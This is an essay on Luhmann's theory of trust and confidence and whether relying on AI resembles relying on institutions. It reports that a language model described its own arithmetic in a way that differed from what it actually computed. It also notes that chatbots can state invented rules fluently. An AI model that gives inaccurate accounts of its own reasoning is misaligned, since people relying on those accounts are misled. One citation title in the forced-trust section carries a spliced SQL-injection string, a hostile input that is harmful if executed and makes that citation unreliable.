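The price of a medicine at the pharmacy is one of many that the manufacturer and the health insurer might have agreed on, and the patient or her insurer pays it. The price doesn't show how the two sides bargained, what the research cost, or who went without the medicine because it was too expensive. The pharmacist sells it to the patient without asking how she earned the money or what she thinks of the trial.

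This is a convincing description of how the woman can take the tablet on Tuesday without a degree in medicine. But the number of people who accepted the result supports it less than it seems to, because the licence, the prescription and the sale all depend on the same trial. If the researchers made a serious mistake that the regulator missed, three more parties will have acted on it, and a high price will not make the tablet work any better. The media carry acceptance of the result along the chain, which is different from evidence for it. Nothing in Luhmann's theory implies Hardwig's condition that the chain must end with someone who has the evidence, so a supporter of the relief thesis has to add it.

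### Less complexity in each part, more in the whole

Winkler describes how the division of labour reduces complexity for each specialist but increases it for society as a whole. People can ignore whatever lies outside their own area, or trust that those who work there know their trade. The added complexity can return to individuals when a problem spans several specialities, or when specialists need so much contact with one another that they save no effort.

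The number of possible pairs explains part of this. Four organisations can deal with each other in six pairs. If each hands some of its work to two new specialised bodies, there are twelve organisations and 66 possible pairs, although each organisation has a simpler job than the original four had.

A few years later, the manufacturer may find that the tablet earns too little and stop producing it, as any firm might. The trial is still sound, the licence is still valid and the doctor still prescribes the tablet, but the pharmacist has none to sell. Nobody along the chain has made a mistake by the standards of their own work, and nobody has the job of looking after the whole chain. Such a shortage fails to meet even Luhmann's modest standard for a well-integrated society, which was that no part should create problems that another part cannot solve.

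Luhmann ruled out the remedy of putting someone in charge of everything, writing in a late text quoted by Winkler that "the renunciation of central control" is unavoidable in a society of this form. A ministry that tried to oversee science, law, medicine and the economy would have to reduce their complexity to something its officials could handle, and would become one more specialised body with dealings of its own.

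Winkler doubts that society simply keeps getting more complex. He notes that people in antiquity and the early modern period also found their times confusing. He thinks societies have always developed ways of limiting complexity, such as borders, rituals and language. The word "horse", for example, lets a speaker ignore the differences between a racehorse and a draught animal. Winkler calls his essay a sketch, and people's confusion is weak evidence of how complex their times were. But he is right that complexity can fall as well as rise. If twelve bodies agreed on one standard form, most of the 66 possible dealings between pairs of them would need no discussion.

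### Technology as functioning simplification

Luhmann called technology "functioning simplification". An engineer isolates a few causes and effects, couples them tightly and shuts out the rest of the world as far as possible. When someone presses the button in a lift, the lift comes, regardless of the weather or what the person had in mind. The definition applies whatever the material, so it covers machines, software and even human behaviour that has become automatic, such as fluent reading, and Luhmann also applied it to computers.

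For Luhmann, the great advantage of technology is that it reduces the need for consensus. Two neighbours who disagree about religion and politics can use the same lift without agreeing on how its motor works. They only need to know how to start it. In this respect technology goes further than money or power, because a baker may refuse a customer's money, but no one has to agree before the lift comes.

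The philosopher Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience, worried about this in *The Crisis of European Sciences* (1936). Early geometry grew out of measuring land, and people could see what their steps meant. With algebra, someone can reach a correct answer by rearranging symbols according to rules, without thinking about what the symbols represent. Husserl compared this to a game of cards or chess. He accepted that science needs such methods, but he complained that scientists had forgotten that the methods got their meaning from the life-world, the everyday world people experience before they do any science. He thought philosophers should recover this insight.

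The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg answered Husserl in a 1963 essay on the life-world and technisation. The essay is both loyal and critical. Durán Guerra (2014), in *¿Es posible una fenomenología del mundo de la vida?*, describes Blumenberg as a very individual phenomenologist who acknowledged Husserl as one of his great teachers. Husserl had described science as an endless task passed from one generation to the next. Blumenberg replied that mortal people can only take part in such a task if they may start from their predecessors' results without first retracing all the reasoning. Doing without insight into that reasoning is therefore part of what makes science possible, even if Husserl was right that something is lost.

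Blumenberg's best-known example is a doorbell. With an old mechanical bell, the visitor pulls a cord and can feel her own movement ringing it. With an electric bell, she presses a button and triggers an effect that others have prepared. The same small movement could just as well switch on a lamp or open a gate. After a while the button becomes so familiar that nobody wonders about it. Held (2012) explains in *Denken ist Ausnahmezustand* that Blumenberg, unlike Husserl, understood the life-world as a state of mind in which everything is self-evident. On that understanding, technology adds to what people take for granted as well as drawing them away from the life-world. Blumenberg's essay is available in English in *History, Metaphors, Fables* (2020), a collection that includes his early philosophy of technology.

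Luhmann drew on this discussion in *Power*, which has a chapter called "Lifeworld and Technique". The discussion also connects to Gehlen, since Plagne (2017) argues in a doctoral thesis that Blumenberg took his understanding of the human being from German philosophical anthropology, and from Gehlen in particular. Luhmann added a way to describe the missing insight without calling it a loss or a gain. A simplification works as long as what it leaves out doesn't interfere.

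People who rely on a simplification can't always see for themselves whether it is "functioning". The neighbours can do without a theory of the lift because they can see whether it has come. The woman with the tablet can't observe its effect in this way. If she has no stroke in the next four years, the tablet may have prevented one, but it is far more likely that she would not have had one even without it. Only someone who compares thousands of patients can tell whether the tablet works, so she has to take its success on somebody's word. Luhmann's phrase covers both cases, but it gives a good reason for confidence only if someone can observe the success.

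He also separated reliability from robustness. A tightly coupled device works reliably because it is unaffected by most of its surroundings, and for the same reason it may fail badly when a condition it does not respond to turns out to matter. The tablet might be reliable in every patient with healthy kidneys but fail in patients with kidney disease.

### Can a closed system take over a result?

The second step of the relief thesis is that others take over an institution's results without examining them. This is hard even to state in Luhmann's later theory. From *Soziale Systeme* (1984) onwards, he described social systems as closed. Each communication in a system connects to others in the same system. According to Baraldi and colleagues, social systems "do not receive information from their environments" but produce it themselves. It then seems wrong to say that the regulator hands a result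 to the pharmacy.

Luhmann wrote both *Trust* and *Power* before he introduced closure, so a supporter of the relief thesis could keep to the earlier theory. But Luhmann later revised that theory, and the revision has merit. When a regulator licenses a new tablet, doctors learn that they have another treatment. Investors learn that the manufacturer will probably earn more, and bid up its shares. A rival firm's lawyer learns of a decision she might challenge in court. Each makes different information out of the same announcement, and none of them comes to know what the regulator's experts know.

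A closed system can still be in contact with its environment. Baraldi and colleagues illustrate this with the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, who pointed out that nerve cells encode how strong a stimulus is but not what kind it is. The brain itself has to produce the difference between seeing and hearing, yet people catch balls and cross busy roads. Baraldi and colleagues also cite Ernst von Glasersfeld, who compared knowledge to a key. A key that opens a lock gives its owner no description of the lock, but if the key doesn't fit, the owner finds out that it is the wrong one.

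The best repair is to say that one party takes over another's result when it acts differently depending on how the other's work came out, rather than when something is handed over. The pharmacy stocks the tablet only because the regulator licensed it, and takes it off the shelf if the regulator withdraws the licence. The pharmacy still works only with its own orders, records and prices, as the later theory requires. Luhmann calls a lasting connection of this kind structural coupling, in which each system carries on its own operations but counts on certain features of the other.

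This repair saves the second step, but in a weaker form. Errors pass along such a connection as easily as truths, and the pharmacy would have responded just as promptly to a licence granted on falsified data. The receiver can also misread a result. A patient may think the licence marks the tablet as the best one available, when the regulator found only that its benefits outweigh its harms for a stated use. A good connection between two institutions makes the second depend on the first, but that dependence is justified only if the first gets things right often enough.

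### Habermas's objection

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas accepted much of this but denied that it was the whole story. He and Luhmann argued in print from 1971, when they published a joint volume, to 1996, when they had an exchange in the *Cardozo Law Review*. English readers may have a one-sided picture of the dispute. Rossbach (2003) complains that most people outside Germany first meet Luhmann through Habermas's "misleading criticism".

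In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas began from the fact that people can coordinate what they do by giving reasons. A speaker who makes a claim implicitly offers to defend it, and a listener may accept it or ask for the defence. Money and power make this exchange unnecessary. A baker and his customer can trade without agreeing what the bread is really worth, and an official can carry out an order she thinks foolish. Habermas thought that money and power could replace agreement in the economy and in public administration, but not in bringing up children, handing on a culture or keeping a community together, because these activities succeed only if the people involved are convinced. A father who pays his son to apologise doesn't thereby make him sorry. Habermas expected damage where money and official power took over such areas, and he called this process the colonisation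 of the life-world.

He also distinguished media that replace reasons from shortcuts that still depend on reasons. A respected scientist's word saves her listeners a long explanation, but only because they suppose she has one. On this view, Luhmann was wrong to put truth on the same list as money. A banknote is worth something as long as others accept it, but a scientific claim that everyone accepts may still be false. When people begin to doubt the claim, they go back to the reasons for it.

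Habermas did not object to relief as such. In *Law and Morality*, his Tanner Lectures at Harvard, he wrote that written law, run by professionals, spares citizens much of the work of settling their quarrels as moral persons without it. Harste (2020), in a paper also titled *Law and Morality*, treats this as common ground between the two men. But Habermas held that legal procedures can make a decision legitimate only if they are open to moral argument, so that those who have to obey could in principle hear good reasons and answer them.

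Luhmann's reply goes back to his book on legitimation through procedure (1969), where he argued that a trial seldom convinces the losing side and doesn't need to. During the proceedings, each party has to commit to a position and reduce a large grievance to a narrow claim. By the end, the loser is left alone with a personal complaint that few others feel they share, and everyone can assume that everyone else accepts the verdict. Harste adds that, for Luhmann, nothing guarantees in advance that a legal procedure will have moral content. Courts, ministries and hospitals also have to decide by a certain date, whereas people can answer any reason with another reason, and a discussion that never ends tends to drift away from its subject.

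Harste's example is the run-up to the Iraq war. In February 2003 the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, told the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that he was "not convinced" and could not go to the public with a case he didn't believe in. Fischer was asking for reasons, and neither power nor money could have replaced them. The invasion went ahead anyway. Harste notes that the formal criteria for military action were clear and that the governments involved broke them, which suggests that even well-established procedures for giving reasons don't guarantee compliance.

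Luhmann was right that modern institutions could not function if everyone affected had to be convinced first. But his reply is about how people come to accept decisions, while Habermas was asking what makes a decision deserve acceptance. A losing party may accept a court's ruling quietly even if the judge was wrong. For the relief thesis, Habermas's point about truth matters more than his point about money. The woman with high blood pressure can pay for her tablets without being given a reason for the price. If they begin to make her dizzy and she asks the doctor whether to keep taking them, the doctor cannot answer by citing the price or the licence. The doctor needs either her own reasons or a colleague who has them.

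## Trust, confidence and system trust

The woman with high blood pressure may have known her doctor for twenty years. She also relies on the regulator, the manufacturer and the central bank, though she has never met anyone who works there. Luhmann explained the difference between these two kinds of reliance in his book *Trust* (1968) and again in a 1988 essay. In the essay, he gives much more weight to whether people have an alternative to relying on something, which varies a great deal among users of AI.

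### Acting as if the future were narrower

Luhmann's first account of trust begins with time. Tomorrow could turn out in far more ways than it will, and nobody can prepare for all of them. A mother who leaves her son with a neighbour for the afternoon knows that the neighbour might fall asleep, go out or let in a stranger. She goes to work as though none of this will happen. Trust, Luhmann wrote, lets people "prune the future so as to measure up to the present". In *Confiança e complexidade social em Niklas Luhmann*, Mota (2016) quotes a similar statement from Luhmann's book, that someone who trusts acts as if the future were more certain.

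Trust narrows only the mother's expectations. Luhmann distinguished the future as people now picture it from the present that will eventually arrive, and he thought that trust affects the picture. The neighbour may take more care because she feels trusted, but the mother's trust does not make a gas leak less likely.

Trusting the neighbour gives the mother a free afternoon. If she distrusted the neighbour, she could still go to work, but she would have to ring every half hour and keep a grandparent on standby. Frederiksen (2017) explains in an encyclopedia entry, also called *Trust*, that Luhmann considered trust more efficient than distrust because it spares people the investigation and calculation that distrust requires. But the mother saves the same effort whether the neighbour is careful or careless, so the saving gives her no reason to believe that the neighbour is careful.

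### Familiarity, personal trust and system trust

Trust takes over from something older that Luhmann called familiarity. In a familiar world, people take things as they have always been and don't consider that they might be otherwise. According to Schmidt (2021), in *Systemvertrauen und Journalismus im Neoliberalismus*, a book on system trust and journalism, when someone disagrees, the others keep believing in their picture of the world and conclude that the dissenter must be unreasonable, malicious or foreign. Luhmann added that people now prefer to blame the dissenter's "complexes".

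Familiarity stops being enough once people see that others are free to think and act differently. But trust still depends on familiarity because, as Luhmann wrote, nobody can trust chaos. The mother can trust her neighbour only because she knows roughly what neighbours do and how afternoons with small children go.

Personal trust is trust in someone we know or can get to know. It usually grows in small steps. The mother may first have asked the neighbour to water her plants, then given her a key, and only later left the child with her. Frederiksen notes that people risk little and learn something at each step, and that trusting someone also creates an obligation for that person to honour the trust.

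Whole societies have relied on such ties. Morgner (2013), in *Trust and Confidence*, gives the example of ancient Rome, where powerful patrons protected dependants called clients. No law secured the relationship. A patron's standing depended largely on his reputation for keeping his word, and the public disgrace called *infamia* served mainly to punish breaches of trust. Such a reputation is useful only among people who have heard of the patron, so it offers little help to a modern shopper, who buys from thousands of strangers.

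Dealing with so many strangers requires what Luhmann called system trust, which means relying on a system to work rather than on people one knows. His main example was money, and he drew much of this example from the German sociologist Georg Simmel.

### Money

In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), Simmel distinguished two kinds of trust that people place in a coin. According to Frederiksen's summary, they trust that the coin is worth what is stamped on it, because a government certifies it, and they trust that others will later accept it at the same value. A market trader who takes a ten-euro note relies on the central bank to have issued it and on her wholesaler to accept it tomorrow. One kind of trust can fail without the other. During runaway inflation, for example, a genuine note may buy half as much on Friday as it did on Monday.

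Simmel also observed that people now know more people than they used to, but know less about each of them. The trader needs to know very little about her customer beyond the fact that he has ten euros.

Luhmann concluded that someone who relies on money relies on a system working. In the passages that Schmidt quotes from the 1968 book, he added that she knows she can't correct anything if the system goes wrong, and that she has to go on trusting it anyway, as if under a compulsion. The trader can ask a builder to redo a badly laid floor, but if inflation cuts the value of her savings by a fifth, she can move what is left into something else but can't bring prices down.

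People learn system trust without noticing and seldom talk about it, and Luhmann thought their silence helps keep it secure. Morgner remarks that people usually regard system trust as less intense than personal trust, although it is more stable. A customer cheated by a cashier may stop trusting that cashier, but she is unlikely to stop using money. Luhmann nevertheless thought system trust was less secure than familiarity, because people know that others made the system and could have made it differently.

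A trader who relies on money also relies on the people who detect forged notes, inspect banks and set interest rates. She lacks the training to judge their work, so she depends on it much as she depends on the money. Frederiksen makes a related point about politics. The philosopher David Hume advised people to design political institutions as though everyone in them were dishonest. A citizen who takes this advice can distrust every minister, but must then rely on the courts and auditors that keep ministers in check.

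### The revision of 1988

In his later essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (1988; electronic edition 2000), Luhmann distinguished confidence from trust by whether the person relying on something considers an alternative. He had earlier sorted trust by whether its object is a person or a system. Someone out for a Sunday walk has confidence that the cars will stay on the road. She doesn't consider an alternative, because such accidents are rare and she wouldn't know what else to expect. Buying a used car or leaving a babysitter alone in the flat takes trust, because the buyer or parent could have avoided the risk by giving up the advantage.

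The difference between confidence and trust is clearest after a disappointment. If a car mounts the pavement, the walker blames the driver or bad luck. If the babysitter falls asleep and the child gets hurt, the parents may blame him, but they also regret hiring him. This difference doesn't depend on how likely harm is, since a babysitter may well be safer than a road.

Luhmann added that trust is needed only where the possible damage is greater than the advantage. Otherwise, as when trying a new brand of biscuits, people can simply calculate that the risk is acceptable.

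Confidence can turn into trust and back again. Elections turn some political confidence into trust, "at least if your party wins", because voters can choose. That trust reverts to confidence when voters come to think that their ballots change nothing. People accept money every day without deciding to, which is confidence, but they need trust to save it or to invest it in one firm rather than another. A patient can see a visit to the doctor as unavoidable or as a risk she has chosen.

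Luhmann had earlier written that people trust the economy and the political system. In 1988, he wrote instead that taking part in such function systems "requires confidence, but not trust". A customer can change banks, but she can't opt out of the economy, so she doesn't get to decide whether to have confidence in it. She can only, as he put it, feel unhappy and complain.

He also wrote that "there is no rational basis for accepting what is unavoidable". This is awkward for the relief thesis. Millions of people rely on institutions every day and get on well enough, but their numbers are poor evidence that an institution deserves reliance if people would have to rely on it whatever they thought of it.

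### What happens when confidence or trust fails

According to Luhmann, people who lose confidence in a system become dissatisfied and alienated. They may withdraw into smaller local worlds or turn to fundamentalism, but this may not affect the system immediately. People who lose trust stop doing certain things. For example, they put off going to the doctor until an illness is advanced, or they don't invest.

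Loss of confidence and loss of trust can each lead to the other. Luhmann's example was wealthy Brazilians who invested in superfluous apartment buildings for other wealthy Brazilians instead of in industry. If they had lost confidence in the country's economy, they would avoid investments that require trust. Industry would then lack capital, and its poor state would give everyone more reason to lack confidence in the economy.

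Luhmann didn't think this circle was inevitable. Stable political conditions can help make trust in investments reasonable again, and good results may then strengthen confidence in the currency. Laws that protect property can make it easier for people to trust one another. People may also have a low opinion of "the banks" but a good experience with their own. Similarly, someone may think badly of the AI industry and still use a translation program every day because its translations have served her well. Luhmann offered no measurements of any of this, and acknowledged that a conceptual distinction is not yet an empirical theory.

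### Three people who rely on AI

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her landlord may keep her deposit of 1,200 euros. The local tenants' association could advise her on Thursday, but she asks a chatbot on Monday and acts on its answer. Her decision meets all of Luhmann's tests for trust. She had an alternative, she could lose far more than the three days she gains, and she will regret not waiting if the answer is wrong. She can also easily stop relying on the chatbot by going to the association next time.

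After forty useful answers, she may no longer think of the association. Her trust has then turned into confidence, even though neither the chatbot nor the association has changed, because Luhmann's distinction depends on whether she considers alternatives. If an answer now turns out to be wrong, she will probably blame the company that runs the chatbot before she blames herself. She can still go back to the association as soon as she remembers it.

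The tenant's position is worse if the association, which now gets few calls, dismisses its advisers and puts the same chatbot on its own website. Remembering that she could call an adviser no longer helps, because the advisers are gone. Luhmann's definition covers both the forgotten alternative and the missing one, but anyone judging whether her reliance is reasonable has to distinguish them, because she can't restore a missing advice service by herself, as she can recall a forgotten one.

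An employee may have no choice from the start. Suppose an insurance company tells a clerk to use an AI system that summarises medical reports. Hakkala, Heimo and colleagues (2018), in *Security, Privacy'); DROP TABLE Users; -- and Forced Trust in the Information Age?*, use the term "forced trust" for cases where people can't choose not to trust an information system, and they find it mostly in government-run systems. In Luhmann's later vocabulary, forced trust is a contradiction because trust requires a choice, so the clerk has confidence at most. The managers have trusted the system, since they could have bought another or none.

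The clerk still has one small choice, which is whether to read the original report as well as the summary. If she gets ten reports a day, she can read them all, so she has reason to regret skipping one whose summary contains a mistake. If she gets sixty, she can't read them all, and she can avoid the risk only by changing jobs. Her manager may still tell her that she should have checked, and then she takes the blame for a risk that somebody else chose.

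Luhmann described this shift of blame on a larger scale. He thought political and economic liberalism tries to turn confidence into trust by insisting on free choice and individual responsibility, while neglecting how much people have to take for granted before they can choose anything. Schmidt applies this to work, where an employer can blame a fall in profits on how individuals do their jobs instead of on a weak economy. Putting an instruction to verify under every AI summary has a similar effect, because it makes the clerk formally responsible for checking without giving her any time to do it.

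The third person applies for a loan of 8,000 euros to repair his delivery van. A model he has never heard of gives him a low score, and the bank turns him down. He never trusted the model. Strictly speaking, he had no confidence in it either, because he expected nothing of it. He did have confidence that banks judge applications competently. He can regret choosing this bank, but he can hardly regret relying on a model he didn't know existed.

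A loan applicant refused by one bank can try another, which helps if that bank judges differently. If all the banks in town buy their scores from the same supplier, he will probably get the same answer from each. Schmidt draws a similar contrast. A patient under anaesthetic has no alternative to her surgeon but can choose another for her next operation, whereas people who felt let down by the banks in the 2008 financial crisis had no other financial system to move to.

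The bank, unlike the applicant, chose the model and can replace it. But its staff learn much more about mistaken approvals than about mistaken rejections. They see a loss in the accounts when a borrower doesn't repay, but they have no repayment record to show that a rejected applicant would have repaid. A complaint from the applicant could supply some of the missing information if someone at the bank has the authority to reopen the case.

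The tenant has at least some reasons of her own for relying on AI, since she chose it and can compare its answers with what happened to her. The applicant has no reasons of his own, so any justification for his reliance on the score has to come from what the bank knows about the model and from whoever checks the bank.

### Giddens on the people at the counter

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens built on Luhmann in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), but gave people a larger role. He used the term "expert systems" for bodies of technical and professional knowledge that shape people's surroundings, not for the computer programs of the same name. As Schmidt explains, Giddens thought that expert systems and money let people deal with one another across great distances of space and time. Anyone who turns on a tap or posts a letter implicitly acknowledges many coordinated actions by people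 they will never see.

Giddens used the term "access points" for the places where lay people meet representatives of these systems, such as a doctor's surgery, a courtroom or the cabin of an aeroplane. Everyone knows, he wrote, that they are really relying on the system and not the person in uniform. But people want reassurance that the person is reliable and that the knowledge they can't inspect is sound. He thought the deliberate casualness of flight attendants probably calms passengers as much as any number of safety statistics.

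He traced this need to early childhood, when an infant first learns to rely on its caregivers. Frederiksen reports that, for Giddens, systems require faith, and trust in their representatives can support it. An access point can also weaken that faith, because it reminds people that fallible humans run the system.

Luhmann also thought that good experiences with a particular bank or doctor could protect a system from a loss of confidence, but he didn't think that taking part in the system depended on personal relations. Many people pay by card for years without speaking to anyone at their bank, which fits his view. But most of them want to talk to a person when the card stops working abroad, which suggests that personal contact still matters when something goes wrong.

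The tenant with the chatbot meets no representative of the company, so the conversation itself is her access point. Its calm, fluent tone may reassure her as the flight attendant reassures a passenger, but the attendant's calm is better evidence that the flight is safe. The attendant has flown hundreds of times, is on the same aeroplane and would probably look worried if something were badly wrong. A chatbot can state an invented rule about deposits in the same tone as a correct one, so the tenant can infer very little from its tone.

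The loan applicant may meet a friendly and honest clerk who does not know why his score was low. She can reassure him about herself but not about the model. Before banks used such models, a clerk could often give the reason or fetch the colleague who had made the decision.

### Is system trust a kind of trust?

Several writers, whose arguments Schmidt collects, have objected that someone who can't choose isn't trusting anything. The sociologist Diego Gambetta thought that what Luhmann called confidence was closer to blind trust or hope, and that it might be wishful thinking by people who have little power to act. Kai-Uwe Hellmann describes it as trust that rests only on seeing no alternative. Franz-Xaver Kaufmann prefers to speak of a system's compulsion. Matthias Kohring complains that Luhmann leaves modern people subject to forces that resemble fate, and gives up too early on a more consistent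 theory of trust in systems.

Luhmann's later vocabulary already meets part of this objection, since it reserves "trust" for cases of choice. He made the change without announcing it, which has confused readers ever since. Schmidt finds a hint of the reason in a manuscript from 1973 to 1975, in which Luhmann noted that psychologists use "confidence" for being sure that something is the case. The editors of *Trust and Power* add that Luhmann never fully reworked his theory of trust to fit his later work on communication, and that he almost stopped writing about the subject in the 1990s. A more recent article, *Trust and society*, tries to repair the theory by treating trust as a "connection medium".

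Other critics doubt that a system is the right sort of thing to trust. Matthias Maring asks whether speaking of trusting markets is a category mistake. The political theorist Russell Hardin, whose view Frederiksen summarises, held that trust always has the form "A trusts B to do X". On his account, B is trustworthy if B has taken A's interests into account because B wants to keep up the relationship. Unlike a babysitter, a currency can't take anyone's interests into account, so it can't be trustworthy in this sense.

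The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that trust in an institution is ultimately trust in the people behind it, such as the staff who are supposed to follow its procedures. This account fits an airline well but fits a bank's fraud-detection network only partly, because no member of staff follows a procedure between a payment going in and a warning coming out. Customers may still reasonably trust the people who tested the network and decided where to use it.

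Hardin's alternative was that people who say they trust a political system can only mean that they expect competent results from it. The relief thesis requires only this expectation. Whether or not it counts as trust, one can ask what evidence supports it and who would notice if it were wrong. "System trust" is then a convenient name for a common kind of reliance, and using the name does not justify relying on the system.

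### AI among small farmers in Morocco

Most research on trust in AI deals with particular products in highly industrialised countries. Attoungbre and Fritzsche (2025), in *System trust and AI between second nature and traditional society*, used Luhmann's theory to ask how system trust in a society affects the arrival of new AI devices. They repeatedly visited small-scale farmers in Morocco, documented the encounters and analysed them as narratives to describe one case in detail.

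They found a mismatch between how trust works in the farmers' local society and how developers design digital applications for a global market. System trust formed around the devices, but the underlying technology appeared as "a kind of second nature" to which the society was exposed, rather than as something for institutions to develop.

Gehlen used the phrase "second nature" for culture, which people make in order to live. For these farmers, the technology seems to have been closer to first nature, arriving from outside like the weather. An ethnographic study of one setting by participant observers can't show how common this attitude is. Attoungbre and Fritzsche expect the difficulties to take other forms elsewhere.

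But the attitude fits Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust, and it has practical consequences. Suppose a device tells a farmer to water his field on the wrong day and he loses part of the crop. If he thinks of its advice the way he thinks of rain, he will count the loss as bad luck and is unlikely to complain to the manufacturer or ask the farmers' cooperative to test the device before the next season.

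## Does the argument for institutions carry over to AI?

A farmer who did have doubts about such a device might hear from its manufacturer that he already relies on plenty of things he can't explain, such as the vaccine he gives his sheep. This reply turns the relief thesis from a description into an argument that relying on AI is reasonable. It has four steps:

1. People reasonably act on results they do not understand.
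2. Working institutions make this reasonable, and nobody has to grasp the whole.
3. AI results enter the same chains of reliance in the same way.
4. So relying on AI is nothing new in kind.

Hardwig's argument makes the first step easy to accept, but that step justifies only some reliance. A man who swallows tablets he found on a bus may understand them as well as the woman with high blood pressure understands hers, but he is still foolish to take them. The second step has to explain the difference, and the third has to show that people who use AI are in her position rather than his.

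If the argument works, people may judge AI by the standards they already apply to medicines and registries. They still have to find out whether a given system meets those standards, because a system can fail even if it is nothing new in kind, just as a new bridge can fall down.

### Does somebody have to understand each part?

Someone understands each part of an airliner. If an engine fails, investigators can take it apart, find a cracked blade and ask a metallurgist why it cracked. Nobody can explain the bank's fraud-detection network in this way, so airliners and Hardwig's physics experiment are weak support for relying on it.

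The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a widely used definition of opacity in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person if, at a given time, she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque to her if she could never know all of this, given the kind of being she is.

By this definition, Hardwig's experiment was opaque to each of its 99 authors, and a large neural network is opaque to everyone. But nobody has shown that such a network is essentially opaque. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, point out that the individual computations in a network remain traceable. They say the difficulty comes from training. Developers can follow the training procedure, which they write in a formal language, but it builds the network from data containing patterns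 that people can't make sense of.

Researchers have begun to understand some of what training produces. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model and traced which components led to an answer. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, components for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced these with components for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that they had found a real step in how the model reaches its answer.

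In one study, tracing a model's computation gave researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. Researchers can partly explain selected answers, often after hours of work on a short prompt, but nobody has yet explained a large model as a whole.

This gap makes mistakes harder to correct. If a surveyor undervalues houses with flat roofs, his employer can tell him what he has overlooked. If a network does the same, engineers may notice the pattern, retrain the network and test it again, but they usually can't find the mistaken assumption inside it and correct that alone.

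### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London answered this kind of worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) by pointing to medicine. Doctors had used aspirin since Bayer began selling it in 1899, but no one knew how it relieved pain until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation.

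Lithium is a more striking case, because researchers still disagree about how it works. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania, and a Danish team tested it against a placebo in 1954. Nobody could have explained its effect to a patient in 1960, but she had good reason to take it because the Danish team had compared treated patients with untreated ones.

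So the second step holds if it claims only that institutions can sometimes make it reasonable to rely on something that nobody understands. The comparison with medicine fits the fraud-detection network fairly well, because the network does one job and the bank can count how many of its warnings were right, just as researchers count strokes.

The comparison fits a chatbot less well. Researchers running a trial decide in advance which tablet they are testing, on which patients and for what. A user may ask a chatbot about deposits and then about a rash, and good answers about deposits are weak evidence that its answers about rashes will be good. Lithium carbonate also stays the same from year to year, whereas a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight and keep the name. A user's year of good experience may therefore concern a system she is no longer using.

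Even the fraud-detection network differs from lithium, because it is used against people who study the bank's defences and look for ways round them. A network that caught nine frauds in ten last spring may catch fewer once fraudsters change their methods. Medicine has a similar problem with bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics, so laboratories keep testing whether old antibiotics still work.

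Even without knowing how lithium works, doctors know that a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, so they measure the level of lithium in the patient's blood. A chatbot's user has no comparable measurement for predicting that the next answer will be wrong.

### Can a willing expert always explain?

Unlike a tablet, a language model will produce an explanation on request, and many designers hope these explanations will lead users to trust AI. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that trust may have to come before explanation. In their view, an explanation can fail even between honest, willing people who share some knowledge.

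They picture what a person knows as a network of connected concepts. A biologist who wants to explain protein folding to a computer scientist has to find a concept they both know, such as optimisation, and build from there to the new one. Neither can see what the other knows, so the biologist has to try one concept after another.

Suppose the explainer has *N* concepts, including the one to explain, and the listener shares *K* of them. If every concept connects to every other, the explainer needs *N*/(*K* + 1) attempts on average. With 300 concepts, 10 of them shared, the explainer needs about 27 attempts. If the listener shared 29 concepts, the explainer would need 10 attempts. But if the explainer had 3,000 concepts and the listener still shared only 10, it would take about 273 attempts. An expert who learns more while the listener learns nothing therefore becomes harder to follow, as would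 an AI system.

Each attempt takes time, and neither side knows how much they have in common. A failed attempt suggests that they have less in common than they had hoped. Suppose that at the start they regard every possible amount of overlap as equally likely. The first attempt then has a one in two chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to one in three, and after nine failures it is one in eleven. If the time an attempt takes is worth a tenth as much to them as a successful explanation, they should give up after the ninth failure, even though the tenth attempt might have worked.

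People who are confident in their estimate of the overlap keep trying longer, because one failure hardly changes their estimate. Truong and colleagues simulated an explainer with 300 concepts and an expected overlap of 10. When the explainer was fairly sure of that estimate, the expected benefit of another attempt rose for a while before it fell, whereas when the explainer was less sure, the expected benefit fell from the start.

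Most of the assumptions make explanation easier than it is in practice. Both sides are honest, gain from success, and never misunderstand each other. The listener accepts any chain of connections, however long, and both sides know how many concepts the explainer has. If explanation can fail under these conditions, it can surely fail between a chatbot and a clerk with sixty reports to read. This strengthens the first step of the argument, because people would have to act on some unexplained results even if every expert were entirely willing to explain them.

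But the model doesn't show that trust is inevitable. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a listener who gets no explanation can reject the result instead of trusting it. The model also doesn't represent whether the explainer is right, so an AI system with a false result would need as many attempts as one with a true result. Truong and colleagues warn that language models can produce compelling but spurious explanations, and that people who accept these explanations may demand fewer in future.

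The model also depends on the explainer already having the explanation and needing only a way to convey it. Truong and colleagues think that AI comes close to this ideal, partly because machines can put tacit knowledge into words. Lindsey and colleagues found a case that counts against this. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Claude correctly answered 95. But when the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, the standard school method, which was not the calculation it had performed.

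The model also simplifies by assuming that every search starts from scratch. In practice, a biologist who finds a good comparison can publish it, and the next biologist can start from it. Textbooks contain many such comparisons. Truong and colleagues treat knowledge as fixed and leave such learning to later research, so the model only weakly supports their suggestion that trust may be "permanently necessary".

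### Technology, partner in communication or institution?

The third step compares AI with whatever else people rely on, so it matters what sort of thing AI is. Luhmann once treated computers as a way of doing familiar work. According to Spreen (2023), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Luhmann argued in a 1966 study of law and automation in public administration that automation needs no special ethics as long as it is equivalent to solving the problem by hand, so that an organisation should reach the same decisions with or without it. A tax office that used a computer to add up figures would pass this test.

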